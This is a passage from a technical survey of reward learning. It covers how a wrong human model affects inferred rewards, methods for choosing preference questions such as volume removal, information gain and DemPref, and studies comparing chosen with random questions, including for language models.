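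Skalse and Abate don't find this example very worrying in itself, because few people are nearly indifferent to everything. But they show that requiring large rewards doesn't solve the problem, because shaping can make rewards large without making preferences stronger. The second person in the table, for example, has rewards in the hundreds but prefers the bench route by only 0.5.

Still, this is the weakest of the three negative results. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that suitable assumptions about the true reward function could rule out the counterexample. For noisy rationality, it would be enough to assume that the person's preferences, with shaping and redistribution removed, are neither extremely weak nor so strong that the person almost never makes mistakes.

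### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result of their own. The reward function has parameters θ, and they measure its error as the squared distance between the true and inferred θ. They measure the error in the human model by its *KL divergence* from the person's behaviour. This is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to the probability the model assigns it. It is 0 when the two probabilities always match.

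In one counterexample, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. They prefer numbers near 0 if θ is near 0 and numbers near 1 if θ is near 1. The learner assumes the person is noisily rational, which is almost right. But when θ is below 0.001, the person is a billion times as likely to pick a number from one tiny interval near 1 as this model predicts. If the learner's only observation comes from that interval, it will infer that θ is close to 1 when it is close to 0.

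Hong and colleagues proved that such a quirk is possible for any dataset and any assumed model in a task with continuous actions, however small the permitted KL divergence. They consider it unlikely in practice because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions that happen to be in the data. It also has to be rare, and with a KL divergence of 0.01, the person in the example would choose from the interval only about once in 2,000 times.

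Their main theorem therefore averages over the data a person would typically produce:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average KL divergence

The KL divergence here is averaged over the states the person visits, under the true reward function only. The number c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, once an action has become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never lead them to choose vanilla.

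With unlimited data, the proof can be short. The learner chooses the θ that fits best, and because of the curvature, any θ at a distance d from it fits worse by at least c × d² ÷ 2. The true θ can't fit worse than the best one by more than the KL divergence, since that is how far it falls short of a perfect fit. So if d is the distance to the true θ, c × d² ÷ 2 is at most the KL divergence, which gives the bound. This argument needs only the assumed model to be strongly log-concave, which a programmer can check. Hong and colleagues also require strong log-concavity of the person's real behaviour.

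The bound works in the three-state task if the learner knows that the reward for moving from the bench to the door is between 4 and 6, and knows every other reward exactly. The first person, whose true reward for this move is 5, chooses the bench over the direct route 62% of the time. A learner that assumes γ = 0.95 infers a reward of 4.74 from these choices. The KL divergence is 0.007 and c is 0.12, so the theorem limits the error to 0.35. The actual error is 0.26.

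Hong and colleagues also proved that the KL divergence itself is at most proportional to the error in the discount or in the transition probabilities. The harm therefore shrinks as the error does, but these bounds can be very loose, so they are little use for estimating it. For the wrong discount in this example, the bound is 200, while the actual divergence is 0.007.

Some simple tasks violate strong log-concavity. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move only when θ is at most 4 or at least 6. It is equally attractive at θ = 2 and θ = 8 but less so between them, so the probability of going up has two peaks as a function of θ.

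### Tests on simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues first tested the bound on three small grids with lava, a goal and a waypoint. The waypoint was worth 1 and the goal 3, and the learner had to infer the goal's value. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and took too many risks to reach the goal. Others discounted the future too heavily and preferred the nearby waypoint. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence.

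The second task was Lunar Lander, where the unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Simulated demonstrators either misjudged the effect of their thrusters or hadn't finished learning to fly. The results followed the same pattern.

For the last test, 10 people played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues pooled the recordings and trained a clone to imitate the players. They then gave the learner human models that mixed near-optimal play with the clone's behaviour in different proportions. The error in the inferred position fell as the clone's share rose, and they saw no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake.

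This is encouraging evidence about a natural human bias, but the test was easy. The demonstrator was a clone of ten people's pooled play, not an individual person. The human models improved along a single path that ended at exactly the right answer, so the test doesn't show what happens when a model is equally close but wrong in some other way. In both tasks, the learner had to infer only one number.

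### Where the two sides part

Hong and colleagues assume that only one θ fits the data best, and treat identifiability as separate from sensitivity to a wrong human model. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems and that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition. The discount example shows that the two issues are connected, because the ambiguity from shaping is harmless when the learner has the right discount but causes an error when the discount is wrong.

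Strong log-concavity excludes this situation. If the learner had to infer all the rewards in the three-state task, shaping could change them without changing the probability of any action. The curve would be flat in that direction, c would be 0, and the bound would no longer limit the error. So the optimistic theorem applies when the learner starts with enough information about the reward function for behaviour to determine the rest. Otherwise, the pessimistic theorems apply.

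Both sides accept that restricting the possible reward functions can help. Skalse and Abate note that their result about the discount no longer holds if the reward function is known to reward only a single transition. But a restriction is safe only if it doesn't exclude the true reward function.

Rawat and Rust report a less drastic restriction from a 2026 paper by van der Laan and colleagues. If a known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state, the reward function can be identified exactly. In the three-state task, one could assume that staying put earns nothing at the bench or the gate. That rules out the second person, for whom shaping would give each extra moment on the bench a reward of −100.

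If the person is noisily rational and has the original rewards, the learner, still wrongly assuming γ = 0.95, would then infer 8.5 for gate to door, −0.5 for gate to bench and 10 for bench to door. These are roughly double the true values of 4, 0 and 5, and they still favour the bench route, so in this case a slightly wrong discount does little harm. But the assumption fails if the person enjoys sitting on the bench.

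The two sides also disagree about whether to plan for the worst case. A single bad pair of reward functions violates Skalse and Abate's definition, whereas Hong and colleagues average over typical data. Skalse and Abate reply that their results about the discount and the environment don't depend on a few odd cases, because every true reward function is far from some other function that the learner can't distinguish from it. Knowing which of the matching functions the learner tends to pick wouldn't help much either, since some true reward function would still be far from its choice.

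Each reply is correct on its own terms, but the counterpart may be absurd, since few people would value reaching a bench at 900 and leaving it at −995. A learner biased toward modest rewards could avoid the problem, but only if the person's true rewards are also modest. Skalse and Abate consider such joint restrictions and expect most of their results to still hold, but that depends on which functions the restriction removes.

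Their choice of distance reflects the same difference in aims. Hong and colleagues measure the error in θ because the robot may later act in an unknown environment, and in some environments even a tiny disagreement about rewards would cause a large loss. Skalse and Abate object that the squared distance between two reward functions can be small even when they rank all policies in opposite order. This objection is serious when θ is a full table of rewards, but much less so when θ is the position of a landing pad. Hong and colleagues agree that better measures exist and suggest them for future work.

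Recent work hasn't settled the dispute, and the positive results still depend on extra assumptions. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that can't observe the state directly and has an imperfect model of how the state changes. The bias in the learned reward shrinks with the square root of the error in the learner's beliefs about the state, so cutting that error to a quarter halves the bias. The proof uses strong convexity, a curvature condition much like Hong and colleagues'. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows the model of the demonstrator to be wrong, but only if the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment matches what the model predicts for some nearby reward function. The discount theorem concerns people for whom such a function may not exist.

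Schwarzer and colleagues cite negative results from both groups as background to their method, which doesn't assume a model of the human. Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned rewards carefully, designing algorithms that tolerate misspecification, and combining demonstrations with other data. In the three-state task, for instance, asking about the single move from bench to door would distinguish the first person from the second, which no number of demonstrations could do.

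## How an algorithm chooses its questions

Asking about the move from bench to door helps only if the learner knows that this is the question to ask. An *active query* is a question that the algorithm selects because it expects the answer to be useful. Most methods for selecting one repeat the same steps:

1. Keep a probability distribution over reward functions, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).
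2. For each candidate question, use a human model to predict how likely each answer would be under each reward function.
3. Score the candidates and ask the person the best one.
4. Update the distribution by Bayes' rule and return to step 2.

The candidates are usually pairs of trajectories, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of known features. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, for example, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) represented the distribution by 1,000 sampled sets of weights and scored half a million pairs of trajectories. Programs with neural-network rewards often score a pair by how much several networks disagree about it. Planning the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows an efficient way to do it, so in step 3 the algorithm plans only one question ahead.

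### Volume removal and information gain

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose questions by *volume removal*. Under Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies the probability of each reward function by the chance of that answer under it. The total then falls below 1, and the missing amount is the volume removed, before the learner rescales what is left. An answer with a predicted probability of P removes 1 − P, so on average a question removes

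volume removed = 1 − the sum of P(answer)² over all answers

Bıyık and Sadigh use the smaller of the two possible removals instead, which puts questions with two options in the same order.

In the two-route example, with both hypotheses equally likely and β = 1, the overall probability that the person answers "fast" is 0.57, so the question "fast or scenic?" removes 0.49. If the learner instead shows the person the same route twice and asks which is better, each answer has a probability of 0.5, so the question removes 0.50 and scores higher. But either answer halves the probability of each hypothesis, and rescaling restores the original values.

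Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that no question with K options can score more than 1 − 1/K under volume removal, and that K identical options always reach this limit. They concluded that volume removal had worked in practice because the search for the highest-scoring question tends to get stuck at some other question first.

Their alternative is *information gain*, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function, measured in bits:

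information gain = H(answer) − the average, over reward functions, of H(answer if that reward function is true)

H is entropy, the sum of −P × log₂ P over the possible answers. It is 1 bit when there are two equally likely answers and 0 when one answer is certain. The first term is large when the learner can't predict the answer, and the second is large when the person would find the question hard regardless of their preferences.

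| Question | Chance of first answer, hypothesis 1 | Chance of first answer, hypothesis 2 | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or scenic? | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.30 bits |
| The same route twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| One with a certain answer under each hypothesis | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

Volume removal scores the last two questions equally, although one is useless and the other is ideal. Near-identical options cause a similar problem. If a robot knows only that a person's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, volume removal may lead it to ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. A correct answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could give one.

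If people never made mistakes, the second term would be zero and both rules would rank two-option questions in the same order. The advantage of information gain therefore comes entirely from its model of how people answer, and depends on that model's accuracy. At β = 0.1, for example, the question "fast or scenic?" would yield only 0.004 bits.

Letting people answer "about equal" partly fixes volume removal, but a question comparing two identical routes still scores highly, even though the learner can't learn anything from the answer. Bıyık and colleagues model the "about equal" answer with a number δ, the smallest difference in reward a person can notice. With δ = 1, someone comparing identical routes gives that answer 46% of the time. The question then scores 0.64, just below the maximum of 0.67, which requires three equally likely answers.

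### How the two rules compare in practice

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules on 100 random reward functions in each of four simulated tasks, including driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching around an obstacle. They measured success by *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the true and learned weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The algorithm learned faster with information gain in every task, whether or not users could answer "about equal". The simulated users also made fewer mistakes on the questions chosen this way, especially the early ones. These users followed the choice formula that the algorithm assumed, so the simulations couldn't show what happens when that formula is wrong.

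The experiments with people partly address this. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 about a real Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a wheeled base. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal more often produced pairs they couldn't tell apart, although the difference was statistically significant only in the two simulations.

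In those simulations, participants then compared two trajectories, each optimal for the rewards learned under one of the rules. They significantly preferred the one from information gain. This is fairly good evidence because it concerns the resulting behaviour as well as the questions. But all the participants had first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers, and people who hadn't might have been harder to learn from.

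The theory behind looking one question ahead is weaker. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on how many questions volume removal needs, but the bound concerns only volume, which a question can remove without teaching the learner anything. Asking about identical routes ten times, for example, removes 99.9% of the volume. Bıyık and colleagues' 2019 paper gave a similar guarantee for information gain. The longer version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), states that information gain has no such guarantee, because the proof would need questions to become less valuable as answers come in, whatever the answers are.

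The two-route example shows how that can fail. If the learner assigns 95% probability to hypothesis 1, asking "fast or scenic?" gains 0.067 bits. If the person unexpectedly answers "scenic", asking the same question again would gain 0.24 bits.

The same example is a problem for the stopping rule in both papers. The algorithm assigns each question a penalty, for example for the person's time, and stops when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. If the learner starts from even odds and every answer is "fast", successive questions gain 0.30, 0.23, 0.11 and 0.04 bits, so with a penalty of 0.1 bits it asks three questions and stops. In simulations, the rule stopped close to the best time.

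Both papers present a proof that stopping at this point is optimal, but the proof covers only fixed lists of further questions. Suppose the learner is 95% sure and each question carries a penalty of 0.07 bits. The rule makes it stop immediately. If it instead asked one question, and asked again only after a surprising answer, it would average a net gain of about 0.02 bits over stopping.

### Starting from a demonstration

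A comparison gives at most one bit of information, so learning many reward weights from comparisons alone is slow. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) proposed combining comparisons with demonstrations. Their method, DemPref, treats the demonstrations as noisily rational and uses them to form an initial probability distribution over the weights. It then refines that distribution using answers to comparison questions.

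Questions can also correct what the algorithm learns from demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Asking them to compare two driving styles could reveal this preference, which no number of recordings of their own driving would show.

In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, DemPref with one demonstration and ten questions reached a level of alignment that took 30 questions without a demonstration in the driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in the reaching task. They found that a single demonstration was reliably useful, but more didn't always help. Three were better than one in Lunar Lander and, early on, in driving, but worse in the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce. Poor demonstrations make the learner confident in the wrong weights, so later answers first have to correct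 that error.

Fifteen people used both DemPref and Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL to teach the real robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. Each person gave five demonstrations for IRL, and one demonstration and 15 answers for DemPref. These amounts had produced similar accuracy in simulation.

In tests with people, the robots trained by IRL did much worse, and many never headed for the goal. IRL had often given too much weight to avoiding the block, which in one of the test layouts stood closer to the robot than it had in training. Participants significantly preferred DemPref, both for its results and for future use.

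But they didn't find it easier. That version chose questions by volume removal and took about 45 seconds to produce each one, and some people complained about the wait.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should always come before questions. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it is given, but a question chosen afterwards can target whatever the demonstration left unclear. This argument proves the claim for a single question, but their proof for several assumes that choosing questions one at a time produces a sequence at least as informative as any other, which isn't guaranteed. In 100 simulated runs per task, putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but only slightly.

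### Several questions at once

Choosing questions in batches reduces the waiting. The learner updates its distribution and searches for questions once per batch, and several people can answer at the same time. But the learner can't use the answer to one question to choose another in the same batch.

The ten highest-scoring questions usually make a poor batch because they tend to be nearly identical. In the two-route example, asking "fast or scenic?" gains 0.30 bits the first time but only 0.19 more, on average, the second time.

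Bıyık and Sadigh describe several ways of making a batch more varied. One of them, *successive elimination*, works as follows:

1. Take the 200 highest-scoring questions.
2. Find the two that are most alike, judging by the differences in features between their trajectories.
3. Discard whichever of the two has the lower score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until ten questions are left.

Another method groups the questions into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) draws the batch from a probability distribution that favours variety. It weights a pair of equally good questions with similarity s by 1 − s², so a pair with a similarity of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.19, while one with a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.99.

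Bıyık and Sadigh proved that successive elimination eventually removes nearly as much volume as the best possible strategy, but the bound is loose. To come within 5% of that strategy, the learner may need three times as many questions if it asks them one at a time, and 30 times as many if it asks them in batches of ten. The figure for batches is higher because the proof assumes that nine of the ten questions in each batch remove no volume. The result also has the same weakness as all guarantees about volume.

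### Questions that would change the robot's behaviour

Information gain measures how much a question reduces uncertainty about the reward function, whether or not the answer affects what the robot does. In the courtyard, the robot should take the paved route whenever the penalty for flowers is above 1.71. If the learner is unsure whether the penalty is 3 or 300, a question that settled this would gain one bit, but the robot would take the same route either way. A question that settled whether the penalty is 1 or 3 would also gain one bit, and the answer would determine the route.

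Many sets of reward weights lead to the same best behaviour, so there are fewer behaviours to tell apart than sets of weights. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) therefore score questions by their effect on behaviour. Their algorithm asks the question that most reduces the largest error the robot could still make in choosing its behaviour.

Lindner and colleagues' *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses information gain, but counts only information that helps identify the best policy. The learner first collects policies that could still be the best, then asks the question that should reveal the most about the differences in return between them. Rewards in parts of the task that none of these policies visits, or that all of them visit equally, don't affect those differences.

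This saves questions when the robot will stay in one environment. If it later has to cross flower beds to avoid something worse, the difference between 3 and 300 will matter, and a learner that asked only about the courtyard won't have learned which is correct.

### Other things to ask for

A learner can ask a person to rate what happens in a trajectory rather than compare trajectories. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020), Reddy and colleagues had the learner make up these trajectories with a model of the environment. It looks for trajectories that it expects to be very good or very bad, that it is unsure about, or that are unlike any it has shown before. The learner can thus find out that driving into a wall is bad without doing it, but only if the model can produce a believable crash.

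In Mindermann and colleagues' *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), an engineer chooses between candidate reward functions based on the behaviour each would produce in a training environment. Suppose the candidates for the courtyard are a flower penalty of 1, which sends the robot through the flowers, and a penalty of 3, which sends it round them. If the engineer chooses 3, the learner should conclude only that the true penalty is probably above 1.71. Offering 3 and 300 would be useless in this courtyard, because both produce the same route.

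A learner can also choose particular states and ask the person to demonstrate what they would do there, as Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed in 2009. In the courtyard, the gate is a better choice than the square above the door. The person's first move from the gate depends on the penalty, but from the square above the door they will go down to the door whatever they think of flowers.

### Choosing the environment for a demonstration

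Potential shaping leaves an ambiguity within one environment that no choice of state can remove. Amin and Singh, and later Cao and colleagues, showed that observing the person in different environments can remove it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, gives an algorithm for choosing these environments from a fixed list. This suits cases where it is easy to change the environment but hard to collect a demonstration, as when a laboratory can change an object's weight but needs a skilled operator to move it.

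The algorithm assumes that the person is noisily rational with a known β and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It measures how informative an environment is about a weight by how much the person's behaviour there would change if that weight changed. If the behaviour wouldn't change at all, demonstrations in that environment provide no information about the weight.

Suppose each demonstration in one courtyard gives the learner one unit of information about flowers and none about lamps, and each demonstration in a second courtyard does the reverse. After nine demonstrations in the first courtyard and one in the second, another in the first would increase the learner's information about flowers by one ninth, while another in the second would double its information about lamps. The algorithm therefore chooses the second courtyard.

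These measurements depend on the reward function, which the learner doesn't know at first, so the algorithm starts with a warm-up that uses each environment in turn. After that, it always chooses the environment that would add the most relative to what the learner already has.

The paper proves that once the warm-up is over, the largest loss in any environment on the list shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the list. If only one environment in a hundred is informative, a learner that cycles through them all uses 99% of its demonstrations on uninformative ones. In an environment that isn't on the list, weights that no listed environment reveals may cause a further loss, which more demonstrations can't reduce.

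The experiments used simulated experts that matched the assumptions exactly. In one set of experiments, the learner saw 100 demonstrations from a choice of ten random environments and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100. The first column of results is for ten environments that all differed to a similar degree, and the second is for ten in which some were much alike and others were distinct.

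| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment only | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments made little difference when they were evenly varied, since all were about equally useful, but it helped considerably when they weren't. The last two rows also show that a reward function learned in a single environment transferred worse than a plain copy of the behaviour, which fits the results on identifiability.

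In a second experiment, the learner chose among 100 small mazes with three goals. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes where walls made every goal unreachable. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares they can reach are worth the same.

The proof covers only the version with a warm-up, but the version without one did better. How long the warm-up must be depends on the unknown reward function, and the bound that can be computed in advance is very loose. The experiments instead used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up.

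If the expert acts on a slightly wrong reward function, the bound on the learner's loss gains an extra term proportional to the expert's own loss, and adding more demonstrations does not remove it.

### Questions people can answer well

Information gain accounts for whether a person can answer, but only through β. It leaves out what they are paying attention to and what they infer from the question. For example, Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that easy questions can make people think the robot has learned less than it has.

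*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with the limits of a teacher's attention. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may carefully keep the mug away from a laptop but forget about the robot's distance from people. A learner that starts from these demonstrations, as DemPref does, may become confident that the person doesn't mind the robot coming close.

Such a learner can also fail to ask the question that would help it most. If a misleading demonstration leads it to assign 95% probability to hypothesis 1 when hypothesis 2 is true, it scores the question "fast or scenic?" at 0.067 bits, compared with 0.30 bits at even odds.

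Merker and colleagues start from an existing method that looks at how much each feature varies across the demonstrations to find the ones the person neglected. A language model judges which features are irrelevant to the task. They then edit the learner's probability distribution before it asks anything:

- For features the person demonstrated well, they keep what the learner inferred.
- For neglected features, they discard it, so that every weight is equally likely.
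- For irrelevant features, they concentrate the weight near zero.

Most of the uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, so ordinary information gain selects questions about them. Before each question, the robot can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about, for example by saying "I'm uncertain about how to handle" the distance to people, and ask them to focus on that feature. To account for this, the human model has a separate β for each feature and sets it to zero for every feature the explanation doesn't mention.

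They tested this on two simulated robot-arm tasks, one with a coffee cup and one with a utensil near a stove, using ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features. The score was the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learner rated highest, scaled by the range of rewards in the test set. Averaged over all 20 combinations of neglected features, the edited distribution scored 13.0% higher than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Most of the improvement seems to come from discarding misleading evidence about neglected features, since adjusting only the irrelevant features helped less.

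Explanations had mixed effects in simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but the score declined as the questions continued. If the person attends only to the distance to people, their answers show that this distance matters, but not how much compared with spilling the coffee. The learner limits the overall size of the weights, so as one grows, the others have to shrink.

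In the user study, 12 people answered questions about the coffee task, ten for each of two neglected features. They did this with both the edited and the unedited distribution, each with and without explanations. Both the edited distribution and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when used with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reduced the reported workload.

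The experimenters told the participants the four objectives and showed them three good trajectories, so the participants weren't teaching the robot their own preferences. The experimenters also gave the algorithm the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when it has to find them itself. In simulation, wrongly classifying a well-taught feature as neglected made the learner discard good evidence and start from a lower score.

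Participants didn't significantly favour the explanations when they ranked the four versions, and didn't feel that the explanations helped them express what the robot needed to learn. One liked knowing what the robot was unsure about. Another wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, a difficulty that also appeared in the simulations. Merker and colleagues suggest adding more features to the explanation as the learner resolves the first ones, but they haven't yet determined when to do this or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

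## Whether chosen questions beat random ones

The studies of information gain described so far modeled reward as a weighted sum of a few features. Most current reward models are neural networks, for which exact information gain is impractical to compute. Researchers have compared approximate rules for choosing questions with random selection, and the rules' performance ranges from clearly better than random to worse.

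### Estimating what a neural network doesn't know

Sampling reward functions from the posterior, as information gain requires, is manageable with a few weights. But a small network that scores a simulated robot's state from 17 measurements, using two layers of 64 units, has 5,377 weights. Even if the posterior were a simple bell curve, the program would need a table of about 29 million numbers to record how the weights vary together. Programs use several approximations instead:

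- An *ensemble* is a group of networks that learn from the same answers but start from different random weights. Each network counts as one sample.
- With *dropout*, the program trains a single network and scores each trajectory many times, switching off a random part of the network each time.
- A *Laplace approximation* centres a bell curve on the best-fitting weights and makes it wider in directions where the fit worsens slowly.
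- *Last-layer* methods fit the whole network but apply Bayesian inference only to its final layer.
- *Subspace* methods pick out a few hundred directions in which the weights can move, and track the posterior only along those.

Ensemble methods usually choose queries by *disagreement*. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses a version in which each network predicts which of two trajectories is preferred. If a fraction p of the networks predict the first, the query's score is p(1 − p), which is highest when the predictions are evenly split.

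Counting votes ignores how far each network's predicted probability is from 0.5. Suppose five networks split three to two on each of two questions. Their probabilities that the person prefers the first trajectory are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 on the first question, and 0.52, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 on the second. Disagreement is 0.24 for both questions, but the information gain is 0.69 bits for the first and 0.0006 bits for the second, almost as little as from comparing a trajectory with itself.

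### The 2017 experiment

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used ensemble disagreement to choose questions about Atari games and simulated robots. Throughout training, contractors compared pairs of clips of the policy's behavior, each one or two seconds long. They typically took 3 to 5 seconds to answer, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

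The model of human answers was the Bradley–Terry rule with one change, an assumed 10% chance that the person answers at random. This keeps the predicted probability of any answer from falling below 5%. Without it, a mistake on an obvious question would have a predicted probability near zero, and fitting the networks to that answer would distort the rewards.

The program chose questions by drawing many pairs of clips and keeping those on which the networks' predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation and reported, from an *ablation* (an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time), that it made performance worse in some tasks. Vitalab's *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024), a summary of the paper, lists a version with random questions and a version that asked everything at the start of training. The second performed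 poorly. Clips from early training can't show a person the situations that a better policy will reach. The timing of the questions therefore clearly mattered, but the benefit of choosing them was uncertain.

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) tested seven explanations for these mixed results, including poor uncertainty estimates and asking too many questions at once. Whether choosing questions helped depended on two properties of the task: how many answers a good reward model needs, and how often the policy produces informative trajectories.

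A rough calculation shows how the benefit of choosing questions depends on the pool and the budget. Suppose a good reward model needs answers to ten informative questions. If half the pairs in the pool are informative, a learner that picks pairs at random needs about 20 questions, while one that always picks informative pairs needs ten. If only 2% are informative, the random learner needs about 500. With a budget of 15 questions, the learner that chooses does better in either pool, but with a budget of 600, both do equally well. If the uncertainty estimate used to choose questions doesn't distinguish informative pairs from the rest, choosing takes as many questions as picking at random.

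### When a poor reward still gives good behaviour

Shin and colleagues studied *offline* learning, where both the questions and the final policy come from a fixed set of recordings. Before comparing query rules, they checked whether the standard benchmarks needed a reward function. They replaced every reward in the recordings with zero or the average reward, then trained policies as usual.

In many tasks, replacing the true rewards with average or zero rewards made little difference. On one set of recordings of the one-legged Hopper, the true rewards gave a score of 1,152, average rewards 1,193 and zero rewards 964. With zero rewards, the training algorithm reduces to behaviour cloning, which works well when the recordings already show good behaviour. No method of choosing questions can show much benefit on such a task if it is judged by how well the policy performs. But in a maze where the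 recorded trips went to random destinations, replacing the true rewards lowered the score from 135 to about 35.

They therefore focused on five tasks in which uninformative rewards substantially hurt performance. In the table, 100 is the score with the true rewards and 0 is the score of a random policy. "Gain" means approximate information gain.

| Task | Random questions | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, gain |
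|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

According to the paper's discussion, ensemble disagreement beat random questions on all five tasks, but in its results random questions did better in merging traffic. Dropout with information gain did worse than random questions on every task. These results are averages of only three runs, and the kitchen scores are especially unreliable because the true rewards and zero rewards both scored only 0.3 there before rescaling, to one decimal place. Ensembles beat random questions most clearly in the mazes, where the learner asked at most about 15 questions and the reward mattered a great deal.

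### Language models

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested ensembles of language models trained on human comparisons and found that using them to choose questions was no better than random sampling. On artificial data, the ensemble was only slightly more accurate when its members agreed than when they didn't, so disagreement was a weak predictor of its errors. A plausible reason is that the members started with identical weights except in their randomly initialized final layers, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

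More recent evidence comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, by an online form of direct preference optimisation. At each step the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge labels some pairs of them, and the model learns from the labels. The judges were other models, not people. One version labelled random pairs. The other chose the same number of pairs in two stages:

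1. Keep the prompts for which the model's answers are most uncertain, measured by entropy.
2. Among those, take the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, which is how much training has raised the probability of an answer compared with the starting model.

The table shows results for harmlessness training with the two strongest judges. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, in percentage points.

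| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, chosen | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.77 | 0.73 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.62 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 0.74 | 0.73 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.86 | 0.79 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 | 0.66 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 0.69 | 0.65 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

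Choosing pairs never meaningfully raised the win rate here, and with GPT-5-mini it produced losses. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers are already varied and relevant, so almost any pair is worth labelling. If so, most of the pool in the rough calculation is informative.

Choosing pairs did help when training was fragile. With Gemma-2B and a judge designed to score safety, random pairs lowered benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average, while chosen pairs left it unchanged. The standard deviation over three runs was 15.9 points, which suggests one run collapsed and the other two were fine. Oh and colleagues say the benefit was much smaller for the stronger models. But with the weakest judge, Llama-3.2-3B also lost 11.5 points with random pairs and only 0.9 with chosen ones.

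The study tested one selection rule, whose second stage is odd because it favors pairs with a large difference in implied reward. The model already predicts the labels for those pairs confidently, so most labels will only confirm what it has learned. The result is good evidence against this rule for small models, but weaker evidence against choosing questions in general.

### Asking about near-ties

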